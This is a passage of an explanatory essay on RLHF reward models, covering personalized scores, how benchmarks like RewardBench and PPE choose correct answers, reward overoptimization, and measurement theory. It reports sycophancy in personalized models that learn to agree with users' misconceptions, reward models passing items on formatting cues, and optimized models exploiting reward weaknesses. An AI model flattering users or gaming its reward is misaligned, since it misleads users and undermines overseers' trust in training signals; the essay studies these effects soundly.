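The differences between the first two rows are within the margin of error. The shared model in the last two rows had trained on much more data, so those rows don't show that personalization does harm. They suggest that a developer with many comparisons from similar users should start by fitting an ordinary reward model. SynthesizeMe helped more when a language model acted as the judge without reward-model training. With the largest model, it raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56.7 to 62.0 percent.

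Evidence about factual prompts is missing. Ryan and colleagues had a language model rate how much each prompt could be personalized, and kept pairs of responses on which five AI judges tended to disagree. In *PRISM-X*, the trained models' advantage was about the same whether people discussed their values, a controversy, their emotional wellbeing or anything they liked, but none of these categories was purely factual. These choices make sense for studying differences in taste, but they leave open whether a personal score would help with a question about a discount, or would be higher for answers that repeat the user's own mistakes.

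### The case for the preference reading

Maya and Tom see the same two answers, so if their scores rank the answers differently, the scores can't both measure correctness. Barreto and colleagues interpret each weight as how much a person values a criterion, and on that interpretation neither ranking is wrong. Ryan and colleagues define the target as the utility that a user assigns to a response, and they count a prediction as correct if it matches the user's choice. By that test, a reward model's prediction of "$100" for Maya would be wrong.

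A personal score can also reward habits that a quality score should penalize. In *PRISM-X*, an AI grader rated the two trained models about half a point more sycophantic than the other two on a ten-point scale. Participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after the researchers accounted for length. If someone regularly chooses responses that agree with them, a model that accurately predicts that person's choices will score agreement highly, including agreement with a misconception.

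### The case against it

The same equation can describe differences in reliability. Suppose the model has only one feature, q, so that r_h = w_h × q. The larger a person's weight, the more consistently that person picks the response with more of q. Someone with a large weight may care a lot about q, or q may be quality and that person may be good at recognizing it, as in Sun, Shen and Ton's account of annotators' errors. Someone with a negative weight may dislike q or consistently misjudge it.

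A developer who interprets the weights as measures of reliability will use them differently. Suppose each annotator's score is quality plus a personal liking for length. The developer can estimate each annotator's liking for length, set it to zero, and use what remains as a single score for everyone. With ratings, a developer can similarly raise a strict annotator's marks, but comparisons don't need this correction.

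Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use a person parameter to decide whose labels to keep. They consider users whom a chatbot sometimes asks to choose between two responses, and who may just click one at random. Their method generates the responses with two different models, one stronger than the other, and assumes

P(user picks the stronger model's response) = ½ + η × (p − ½)

Here p is how often the stronger model gives the better response, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If p is 0.8, a user who picks the stronger model 65 percent of the time has an η of 0.5. The developer then trains only on labels from attentive users. (Dawid and Skene's method likewise gives each annotator personal numbers and treats them as error rates.)

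Someone who reads every response carefully but likes the weaker model's shorter answers could pick each model half the time. The method would then estimate η near 0 and might discard that person's labels. Cai and Li also define p as the share of the whole population that prefers the stronger model's response, so by their definition an attentive user is one who agrees with popular preference. A developer who treats a person parameter as reliability therefore doesn't have to interpret the score as a measure of quality either.

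Quality can also depend on who is asking. A recipe for peanut noodles is a bad answer for someone with a peanut allergy, even if that person forgets to check the ingredients and likes how it sounds. If a developer added the allergy to the prompt, an ordinary score could reflect it. In such cases, the person index substitutes for facts about the user that the prompt leaves out.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this idea. For each question, they had a list of what that user needed from an answer. A language model wrote one response that met those needs and one that deliberately avoided them. The researchers chose arts, lifestyle and society as topics so that the answers wouldn't depend only on looking up facts. The best reward model picked the response that met the user's needs for 72 to 76 percent of the users, depending on the topic.

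That model had no information about the users. Ma and colleagues suggest that individual needs overlap with what people generally want. The rejected responses were also slightly worse in general, averaging 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Adding the users' past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when another model first used those questions to infer what the user needed.

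This argument works for the person who asks, but not for an annotator who judges somebody else's question. Maya's peanut allergy has no bearing on which noodle recipe is better for a third person. In PRISM, participants wrote the prompts and judged the replies, so a difference between two people's scores could reflect their circumstances. When annotators compare responses to other people's prompts, a difference in their scores can reflect only their tastes, errors or understanding of the task. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models' scores for personalized responses correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, and concludes that ideally users should judge the responses personalized for them. That would be an improvement, although a user with an allergy could still choose the wrong recipe.

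Fitting a model to each person commits a developer to the preference reading only if the developer also uses Maya's own weights to choose what Maya sees and then judges success by her next choice.

### What anonymous comparisons leave out

All of these methods need to know which labels came from the same person. Suppose people compare a short, a medium and a long answer. In one population, half of them rank short over medium over long, and half rank them in the reverse order. In another, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so we couldn't tell the two apart from anonymous comparisons, however many we collected.

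Two labels from the same person would help tell the two populations apart. In the first population, everyone who chooses short over medium also chooses medium over long, while in the second only a third do. A ranking of all three answers provides the same link between one person's choices, and Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying annotators' types requires rankings of three or more responses. According to Barreto and colleagues' theory, it is better to spread a fixed number of labels over as many annotators as possible. With only one label per person, however, the annotator codes would be useless for finding types.

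Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what different kinds of data reveal about a single comparison. They add the possibility that some people have no preference and choose at random because they have to choose. If 70 percent of labels favor A, the possibilities include these:

| How the labels arise | Same answer twice | Chooses "no preference" if allowed |
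|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A but wavers | 58% | 0% |
| 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | 100% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A and 60% keep changing their minds | 70% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A and 60% have no preference | 70% | 60% |

With only anonymous forced choices, a developer can't tell any of the rows apart. Asking people twice doesn't separate the last two rows, and adding a "no preference" button doesn't separate the first three. A developer who has both repeated answers and "no preference" responses can measure how much of the disagreement is stable and how many people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove this mathematically and check it on artificial data.

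Shirali and colleagues show that linking labels from the same person is useful even when the aim is one chatbot for everyone. Standard estimation methods can't use anonymous labels to recover a response's average value to users, or how much that value varies between types of user. With two labels from each person, even on different prompts, the researchers can estimate the variation and use it to correct the training.

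### Separating taste from reliability

Knowing that a disagreement is stable doesn't explain it. Saravanan and colleagues note that it could come from lasting differences in values or from something less interesting, such as different understandings of the task. If Maya picks the $96 answer every time, she may like its friendliness, or she may not know how to calculate the discount.

Cai and Li face the same difficulty. If a user picks the stronger model's response 60 percent of the time, the user could be fully attentive and that response could be better in 60 percent of cases. Or the stronger model's response could always be better, and the user's attentiveness could be only 0.2. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to find out how often the stronger model's response is better. This works if the experts' judgment is the right standard, which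 is easier to accept for arithmetic than for poetry.

For the shirt question, a developer could change one thing at a time. Maya could first compare two equally friendly answers, one with $96 and one with $100. If she picks $100, she can probably calculate the discount, and her choice of the friendly $96 over a bare "$100" looks more like taste. The friendly tone might still have made her check less carefully, so the developer could show her the calculation and ask her to choose between the original two answers again. If she switches to "$100", her first choice was a mistake by her own standards, and even a developer who only wants to know her preferences should use the second. If she keeps the friendly answer, knowing that the price is wrong, she prefers it.

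If two readers rank a pair of poems differently and both keep their rankings after hearing everything a critic has to say, that is good evidence that their tastes differ. The critic could still argue that they disagree because one of them can't hear the meter.

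## What do reward model benchmarks assume is correct?

Each item in a reward model benchmark is a prompt with two or more responses, one of which the designers have marked as best. The reward model passes an item if it gives that response the highest score, and its accuracy is the share of items it passes. On the shirt question, a designer who follows the arithmetic would mark "$100" as best, and one who follows the 69 annotators would mark the $96 answer. Any reward model that passes one version must fail the other, so accuracy means little unless we know how the designers chose the best responses.

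### Where the designated answers come from

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark of this kind, has about 3,000 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the task harder by putting one correct response among four for most prompts, so guessing gives 25 percent instead of 50. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model still finds the correct response when the wrong one has the more attractive style. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which keeps people's votes separate from checkable answers. Another benchmark, RMB, uses AI judges. Their labels come from five sources:

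| Source of the label | Examples | Why the designated response counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | Code and math in RM-Bench, half of PPE | It passes a test or matches a known answer |
| Deliberate damage | Chat in RM-Bench | The designers put errors into the other one |
| AI judges | RMB, factual questions in RewardBench 2 | Language models judged it better or more accurate |
| Designers' or experts' judgment | Safety in RewardBench 2 | It follows the policy that the designers adopted |
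| Crowd choice | The other half of PPE | A visitor to Chatbot Arena voted for it |

Designers have to make choices even about checkable answers, which seem the least controversial. Some RewardBench 2 prompts add a constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks whether each response obeys it. The designers couldn't say whether a poor response that obeys is better than a good one that doesn't, so they took all four responses from the same language model to make the responses about equally good otherwise. They also dropped constraints that tended to spoil the answer. The label is reliable because the designers avoided the trade-offs that annotators have to make.

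A reward model can also pass such items for the wrong reason. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* points out that in RewardBench's math items, the preferred solution often puts its result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the words "# Answer". A reward model that had learned to give boxed results higher scores could pass these items based on formatting alone.

Benchmark designers who deliberately damage a response know it is worse than the original without having to judge how good the original was. For RM-Bench's chat items, the designers inserted factual errors into responses by GPT-4o. But inserted errors may be unusually easy to spot. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with errors that language models had made on their own than with inserted ones.

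The factual items in RewardBench 2 rely on two AI judges. GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each four, and the designers discarded the roughly 30 percent of items where the two disagreed. One rejected response describes a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" in Test cricket. Two judges are unlikely to miss an error like that, but they could share a subtler misconception, and the benchmark would then penalize a reward model for preferring the correct response. For math, the designers took the most common answer from several language models as correct, but they then checked every item by hand.

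The correct answers to the safety items depend most on the designer's standard. In one item, a user wants to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the response labeled correct is a refusal. Someone who thinks adults should be allowed to take that risk would choose differently, and no test could show that they were mistaken. Malik and colleagues left out several categories in which people disagree about what a chatbot should do. This makes the remaining labels easier to defend, but they are still judgments rather than facts.

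Both RewardBenches were meant to measure something other than what people like. Lambert, RewardBench's first author, argued in the Interconnects newsletter post *Why reward models are key for alignment* that developers need to show that reward models encode "a specific notion of reward" and not human "preferences". Malik and colleagues chose tests of accuracy for RewardBench 2 because they thought human choices too subjective to prescribe as a target. But a RewardBench 2 score combines several notions of reward, because it is an unweighted average over six kinds of item and mixes the results of programs, AI judges and a safety policy.

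### Can one reward model do well on both votes and facts?

In one half of PPE, 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on 16,038 comparisons. For the other half, Frick and colleagues took questions from five existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and following instructions, and had a language model answer each one 32 times. The reward model must rank a correct answer above an incorrect one from the same language model. Frick and colleagues also included a crude baseline that always favors the longer response.

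| Reward model | Agrees with the vote | Ranks the correct answer higher |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins | 59.8% | 46% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest (2025) | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, best (2025) | 79.8% | 87.2% |

The length rule predicted votes slightly better than OffsetBias, but it did worse than guessing on the checkable questions. It picked the correct program only 31 percent of the time. Part of a reward model's success at predicting votes can therefore come from relying on a feature, such as length, that is useless or harmful for finding correct answers.

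Even so, the best reward models do well on both halves. Athene led the other reward models on both in 2024, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores on both. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the two halves across 17 reward models, but three of those were weak models they had deliberately trained on reversed labels, and such models do badly on everything. Without these three, the published scores have a correlation of about 0.63.

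How Liu and colleagues prepared their data may help explain their results. They describe their target as the "true" human preference distribution, but they required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have code run before judging it. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had guidelines for each item and the checking tools, the score rose to 74.2. Reversing pairs whose original labels looked "incorrect" improved the results further. Labels produced this way are closer to judgments of quality than to a survey of taste. However, most of the benchmarks in the average reward correctness, so the gain doesn't show that checked labels better predict what people like.

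High scores on both halves also don't show that preference and correctness agree. The two halves use different pairs of responses, so a reward model could rank answers to science questions by correctness and replies to casual messages by tone, and score well on both. The votes include 2,564 on math prompts, but PPE doesn't record which of those responses were right. If it had both labels for every pair, any reward model would get the shirt question wrong in one half or the other. To learn how often such conflicts occur, researchers have to compare people's choices with the facts on the same responses, as the experiments on misconceptions and long stories did.

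### Does higher accuracy lead to a better chatbot?

A developer who uses a benchmark usually wants to know which reward model will train the best chatbot. Frick and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict this by using nine reward models to train nine copies of the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with direct preference optimization. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. The best copy was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model, and four copies did no better than the original. PPE's scores predicted these ratings fairly well, with a correlation of up to about 0.8. Among these leading reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower ratings.

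Accuracy on votes was the best single predictor of which chatbot would be best, ahead of accuracy on checkable answers. Frick and colleagues explain that correctness and human preference "do not necessarily align". But votes also decided which chatbot was best, so the comparison favored accuracy on votes almost by design. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, accuracy on votes became a slightly worse predictor and accuracy on checkable answers did not. A developer who cared only about correct answers would have needed a different way to judge the chatbots.

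Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results on other tasks, most of which had known answers. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with success. In reinforcement learning, higher benchmark scores did not reliably go with better results. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 each raised the same language model's score on the final tasks from 54.1 to around 60. Three others scored 69 to 73 on the benchmark, but the language model trained with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4. Those three had been built on a different base model from the language model being trained, a mismatch that benchmark scores couldn't reflect.

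Other projects have found the same gap. In *R-Align* (2026), two AI judges had similar benchmark results, but the language model trained with one kept improving, while the model trained with the other collapsed even as its reward kept rising. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a smaller reward model tended to push the language model towards longer outputs, and that such weaknesses mattered more than RewardBench scores.

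Part of the reason is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few help. Versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes usually predicted the final results better, though the correlation was sometimes weak. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted final results better than its average score did. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any weakness it finds.

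So a reward model's success or failure in training doesn't show whether the benchmark's labels are right. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that developers often use human approval both to train a model and to evaluate it, so the same failures can affect both steps. A chatbot that had learned to answer $96 would do well with evaluators who make the same mistake as the annotators.

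### Gold reward models

Researchers can avoid paying evaluators by using another reward model's scores to define which responses are good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their "gold" model. They scored pairs of responses with it and always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. Then they optimized a language model's responses against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

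The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, an effect known as *overoptimization*. When the proxy picks the best of n responses, the gold score follows

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL again measures how far the chosen responses have moved from what the language model would normally produce, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at d = 2, when the proxy chooses among about 150 responses, and falls back to 0 at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the term β × d becomes β × log d. Larger proxies and more labels both raised gold scores.

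Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, the gold score would rise by half as much as the proxy's score and, under Gao and colleagues' assumptions about the noise, would never fall. The proxies must therefore have had another kind of error, such as overrating some unusual type of response that becomes common only under heavy optimization.

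In the experiment, the researchers define the gold model's output as the truth. They also assume perfect labels, whereas InstructGPT's human annotators often disagreed. Every failure in the experiment is therefore a failure to copy the gold model, because the labels can't favor a worse response.

But the gold model was trained to predict the choices of InstructGPT's annotators, whose instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness. Suppose it ranks the friendly $96 answer above "$100". A proxy that copied it perfectly would teach the language model to say $96, and the gold score would rise. If heavy optimization later made the language model answer "$100" more often, the gold score could fall as the answers became more accurate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as a fall in "true reward", but in Gao and colleagues' experiment the only "true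 reward" is the gold model's score.

The main finding doesn't depend on the gold model being right about quality, and would hold even if that model reflected taste or somebody's prejudices. If developers optimize hard enough against an imperfect copy of the gold model, their outputs eventually score worse on the gold model itself, though a better copy lets them optimize further before that happens. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits when GPT-4's choices replace the gold model and developers skip the separate reward model.

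The gold model only predicts people's choices, so a peak in the gold score doesn't show that responses are at their best then, or that they improve at all before then. The peak may not even show when people like the responses most, because the gold model may predict choices badly for the strange responses that heavy optimization produces.

### Does every benchmark presuppose the quality reading?

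A benchmark can have right answers without measuring quality, because a reward model can also be wrong about what people prefer, just as an annotator can wrongly guess what most people find offensive. In the half of PPE built from votes, the right answer to each item is whichever response a visitor chose, so accuracy means agreement with the visitors to one website in 2024. Benchmarks that test how well a reward model predicts a particular user's needs narrow the population to one person.

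As with annotators' errors, it matters what would correct a label. In PPE's checkable half, votes for a program that fails its tests wouldn't change its label, and the tests would still decide if experts disagreed. Frick and colleagues do say they assume that experts would always prefer correct answers, which makes those labels sound like a forecast of expert preference, but they never asked any experts. The designers would change the tattoo gun label if they changed their policy. In PPE's vote half, only better evidence of what people prefer would change a label.

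The "Ties" items in RewardBench 2 seem to be the strongest case for the quality reading, though they penalize only strong preferences among correct answers. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every correct color above every wrong answer, and the scores of the correct colors must differ by less than the gap between right and wrong. A reward model that accurately predicted people's choices could therefore lose points if people strongly preferred blue to yellow, but it would pass if their taste in colors was mild and nearly everyone rejected wrong answers.

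The readings also imply different maximum scores. A perfect reward model would get 100 percent on checkable answers, even if most people got them wrong, but it couldn't do so on votes that divide people. If 70 percent of people prefer the soap advice for the carpet, a reward model that always ranks it first will match a random person's choice 70 percent of the time, and no model could do better without knowing who was choosing. That is still higher than the rate at which two randomly chosen people would agree with each other, which is 58 percent.

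For comparisons without ties, the rate at which two people agree puts a limit on accuracy:

highest possible accuracy = ½ + √( (agreement − ½) / 2 )

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. With that rate of agreement, the best accuracy a reward model can reach is between 73 and 84 percent. It is 84 percent only if people divide in the same proportion on every pair. If people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it is 73 percent, the same as the agreement rate.

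*TripScore* (2025), a project on AI travel planning, makes a similar calculation for judgments with three possible labels. Its annotators agreed with one another 71.7 percent of the time, from which it infers that each matches a "latent truth" 83.9 percent of the time. A model that agreed with annotators 60.3 percent of the time would then match the truth 68.9 percent of the time. The arithmetic would be the same if there were no correct label and 83.9 percent were the share of people who choose the most popular one.

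The best Skywork model's two PPE results therefore can't be compared directly. It scored 87.2 percent on checkable answers, so it ranked a wrong answer above a right one in the other 12.8 percent of pairs. On votes, it disagreed with the voter in 20.2 percent of pairs. Some of those disagreements must also be the model's mistakes, but the rest could be cases where the voter was in the minority. PPE can't show how many are, because each pair has only one vote.

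## Is there anything behind the score besides the labels?

The score could only summarize the choices annotators made and predict the choices they would make. Or it could estimate something that exists apart from the labels and helps explain them, as a thermometer reading estimates a temperature. This question is separate from whether the score measures preference or quality. Whoever believes the score estimates something behind the labels may take that thing to be an attitude, such as how much people like a response. Borsboom and colleagues list attitudes, along with extraversion and spatial ability, as examples of latent variables. Someone who thinks there is nothing behind the labels can still call the score "preference" or "quality", but either word then only names a pattern of choices.

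The answer matters more for the quality reading, which needs a standard separate from the labels if annotators can be wrong about quality. The preference reading works either way, because a preference could be a state of mind or just a tendency to choose.

### Yule and Pearson

Statisticians had a version of this argument more than a century ago. Fillmore-Patrick (2024), in *The Logit Model Measurement Problem*, describes a dispute between George Udny Yule and his former teacher Karl Pearson about data that come in two categories, such as whether a patient died or recovered. Suppose 90 of 100 treated patients recover, and 60 of 100 untreated ones do. The odds of recovery are 9 to 1 with treatment and 3 to 2 without it, so treatment multiplies them by 6. Yule turned this odds ratio into a measure of association between −1 and 1:

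Q = (odds ratio − 1) / (odds ratio + 1)

Here Q is 5/7, or about 0.71, and the calculation uses only the four counts.

Pearson thought that death and recovery were crude signs of a continuous quantity, the severity of the attack, and that patients died when severity passed some threshold. He fitted underlying continuous distributions to the counts and measured the association between those distributions. Yule objected in 1912 that the hidden distribution was "unnecessary and unverifiable". Pearson and a colleague replied that this was "the old controversy of nominalism against realism", with Pearson on the side of realism. As Fillmore-Patrick notes, Pearson never directly answered Yule's main point that nobody could confirm a hidden quantity from the counts, even if one existed.

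The Bradley–Terry model can be interpreted either way. If 69 out of 100 annotators choose the $96 answer to the shirt question, the natural logarithm of the odds, 69 to 31, is 0.8. For a follower of Yule, the score difference is only that number. A follower of Pearson would take McFadden's hidden utilities literally, as amounts in annotators' heads that explain their choices. The statistician Carolyn Anderson, whom Fillmore-Patrick quotes, writes that such a hidden continuum "may be utility, preference, skill, achievement, ability, excellence" or something else. A developer who sides with Pearson therefore still has to decide whether the score measures preference or excellence.

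Yule's position is harder to defend for reward models than for patients. Most pairs of responses have one label or none, so there are no observed odds for the score to restate. The score has to stand for the labels annotators would give if asked. That already goes a little beyond the data, because it assumes annotators have stable tendencies to choose one way or the other.

### There must be something to be wrong about

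Borsboom and colleagues argue that latent variable models make sense only on a realist view. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. Jane may still be more intelligent, and the theory behind the test gives the probability of such a mistake. But the ranking can be mistaken only if there is a truth about which of them is more intelligent. As they put it, "there must be something to be wrong about". They also argue that nobody can estimate a value that doesn't exist.

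Research on reward models often describes the score as an estimate of something real. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) assumes that every response has a fixed "oracle utility". It proves that, under certain conditions, a neural network's score differences approach the true differences in this utility as comparisons accumulate.

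The argument from error is sound, but it may prove little. A poll of 100 people can be wrong about what share of the population prefers A, but that share consists entirely of people's tendencies to choose. Showing that the score measures an amount of quality, or an amount of liking, takes a further argument.

Borsboom and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of model. In a *reflective* model, a hidden trait explains the answers, as when dominance makes people more likely to agree that they would make good military leaders. In a *formative* model, the variable is an index built from the data. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and neighborhood, so a raise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it.

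The Bradley–Terry formula is reflective, because the choices depend on the scores. But trained scores can look more like an index, as socioeconomic status is. The scores for the wedding toasts are an index of how a divided group voted. It's hard to see what they could be a hidden cause of, because the fitted ranking didn't match any annotator's own.

A good fit wouldn't show that there is anything behind the score besides the labels either. The Rasch model, which psychologists use for test answers, has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a person's ability minus a question's difficulty in place of the difference between two scores. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration that coin tosses recorded as test answers fit the Rasch model perfectly. Labels from annotators who tossed a coin for every pair would likewise fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with every response getting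 the same score. In another of their examples, a model with five continuous personality traits and a model with six distinct personality types imply the same averages and correlations, so researchers can't tell from those figures whether people differ by degree or by kind.

### Doing without a hidden quantity

Operationalists avoid the problem by defining the score by the procedure that produced it. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a concept means the operations scientists use to measure it, and the psychologist Edwin Boring had already written that intelligence is what the tests test. On this view, a reward model's score is the number produced by asking particular annotators a particular question and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to their answers.

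Borsboom and colleagues object that, under strict operationalism, each set of operations defines a separate concept. In a three-question test, the first two questions would measure one thing and the last two another, so the whole test couldn't measure a single thing. By the same reasoning, if a developer added a second batch of comparisons to a dataset, it would define a new quantity and couldn't provide more evidence about the old one.

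A developer who takes a more cautious operationalist view can define the score, for now, by the procedure that produces it and leave open what drives the labels. The developer can still check whether fresh labels produce the same ranking, improve the instructions, and make a stronger claim once there is evidence for it. Until then, the developer should say only that InstructGPT's contractors, following their instructions, would tend to choose a certain response. This position is honest, but few developers could keep to it in practice, because customers will take "helpful" in its ordinary sense when a company announces that training has made its chatbot more helpful.

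Empiricists use models with hidden quantities but believe only that the models fit what people can observe. Peterson's *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences* defends this position against Borsboom and colleagues and against Hood, a milder realist. Hood holds that researchers can propose a hidden trait without believing it exists, as long as they think evidence could in principle justify the belief. Peterson replies that a good fit can't justify belief when incompatible models fit the same data. In Peterson's example, 1,200 people responded to twelve statements about their work. One model uses all twelve statements to measure their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, another uses only six, and both pass the usual tests of fit.

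The example is weaker than the point it illustrates, because the two models look like a longer and a shorter questionnaire about the same three needs. Reward modeling provides a better example. A 70–30 split fits equally well whether ε stands for annotators' errors about quality or for differences in their tastes, and those explanations conflict. An empiricist developer could use either explanation to predict choices without believing either, but could not say whether a reward model that ranks $96 first needs fixing.

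A realist can look for evidence beyond fit. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), benchmarks that are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning should agree with one another more than they agree with benchmarks of other things. Similarly, if votes, expert ratings and factual checks all ranked responses the same way, and word counts didn't, that would be some evidence that the first three reflect a shared quantity. Agreement among several groups of annotators would be weaker evidence, since they might all just like long answers. The actual evidence is mixed. Reward models that predict votes well also tend to identify correct answers, but Arena found only a weak correlation between chatbots' scores from votes and their scores for accuracy.

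The word "latent" can also make the hidden quantity sound more mysterious than it is. *Latent variable theory* (2008) argues that observed and latent variables differ only in how we know about them, and that a variable is latent when we could be wrong in inferring it from the data. A developer who does the arithmetic can observe that $96 is incorrect, but that fact is latent for a developer who has only the labels.

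### An unknown unit

Fillmore-Patrick argues that formulas of this kind can't measure a hidden quantity even if there is one. The argument starts from the requirement that measurements be comparable. Suppose people report their height by counting how many times the nearest object fits between their head and their feet. If one person gets 10 and another gets 9, we can't tell who is taller, because one may have used a shoe and the other a book.

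The unit in a logistic model has a similar problem. In ordinary linear regression, a statistician can estimate how much variation in the outcome the model leaves unexplained. That's impossible when the outcome is hidden, so the logistic model fixes the variance of its error term at π²/3, or about 3.29, whatever the true amount of unexplained variation. This fixed variance sets the unit for everything else in the model.

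In Fillmore-Patrick's example, an outcome has a variance of 10. A model with one predictor explains 5 and leaves 5 unexplained. A second predictor, unrelated to the first, explains 3 more and leaves 2. In linear regression, adding it doesn't change the first predictor's coefficient. A logistic model scales the unexplained variance to 3.29 in both cases, so the first predictor's coefficient grows by a factor of about √(5/2), or 1.6, although that predictor's effect hasn't changed.

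Fillmore-Patrick writes about psychological measurement, not reward models, but the argument should carry over because the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic model. Suppose two companies collect labels comparing the same two responses, A and B, and A is ahead by a certain hidden amount. One company's annotators read carefully, and 83 percent of their labels favor A. The other company's annotators rush, and only 69 percent of their labels do. The first company's reward model will put A ahead by 1.6 and the second's by 0.8, though the hidden gap is the same. Two reward models could also both put A ahead by 0.8 when the hidden gaps are quite different.

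This can affect training. In the earlier example with τ = 0.1, a gap of 1.6 instead of 0.8 would make A nearly 9 million times as common as B instead of nearly 3,000 times. A developer who replaced one reward model with the other would need to adjust τ to get the same result.

The argument doesn't apply if the score difference only represents a probability. In every reward model, a difference of 0.8 means a 69 percent probability that an annotator prefers A, though each model's probability refers to its own annotators. Fillmore-Patrick concedes that logistic models might measure probabilities. So a developer can still read the difference as the share of a population that prefers A. But the argument applies equally to anyone who reads the score as an amount of quality or as an amount of liking in people's heads.

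A partial remedy may be for developers to run two reward models on the same responses and check whether one model's score gaps are consistently, say, twice the other's. That would give them a conversion rate, much as measuring one table with both a shoe and a book shows how the shoe compares with the book. The conversion would be valid only if both models estimate the same hidden quantity, which the developers would have to establish separately.

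The unknown unit doesn't affect the order of responses within one reward model, because changing the unit multiplies every score by the same positive number. Fillmore-Patrick considers a similar reply and objects that the order within a model ranks predictors by importance, while researchers wanted to rank people or things by the hidden trait. That objection doesn't seem to apply to the basic Bradley–Terry model, where each response has its own coefficient as its score, so ranking the coefficients ranks the responses.

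The order can still be wrong for a different reason. For example, the divisive roast scored lower than a toast, even though most annotators ranked the roast higher.

### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that an order is all a developer needs. Their condition, which they call *order consistency*, is that for any two responses

(r̂1 − r̂2) × (r1 − r2) > 0

where r is the true reward and r̂ is the reward model's score. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5, and a reward model returns the cubes of these numbers, 8, 1.7 and 0.1. Its choice probabilities will be badly off, but a program that generates all three responses and keeps the best will keep the same one.

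If only the order matters, developers don't need the Bradley–Terry formula. Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to predict, from each response alone, whether it had won its comparison, and used the output as the score. They ran more than 12,000 experiments, using other reward models to label the comparisons and score the results. At picking the best of 500 responses, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. So the success of Bradley–Terry reward models is only weak evidence that annotators' choices come from hidden scores that follow the formula.

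Sun and colleagues claim that the order of the scores is enough for picking the best of several responses and for some related methods. But reinforcement learning with the usual penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. With τ = 1, the original scores of 2.0 and 1.2 make the first response 2.2 times as common as the second, while cubing the scores makes it more than 500 times as common.

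The theory also assumes that annotators rank a pair correctly at least half the time, and more often when the true gap is larger. The annotators who judged the shirt answers did not meet this condition. The condition also doesn't define the true reward r, which could be either average liking or quality.

Another experiment used labels that compared responses to different prompts. This improved the results, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. Such comparisons could in principle show how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another, which ordinary comparisons don't. Reward models supplied these labels too. A human annotator asked whether a poem was better than a proof would reasonably want to know what "better" meant. The natural interpretation is that the poem is better as a poem than the proof is as a proof, which presupposes standards for each.

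### What sort of fact is quality?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that most labels in RLHF are "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, which assess responses by a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness. An annotator who says which response follows the instructions better is applying a standard, not reporting which response they would enjoy as a user. The label is evidence about that standard, and developers misdescribe their goal when they call it finding the "true reward function" in somebody's head.

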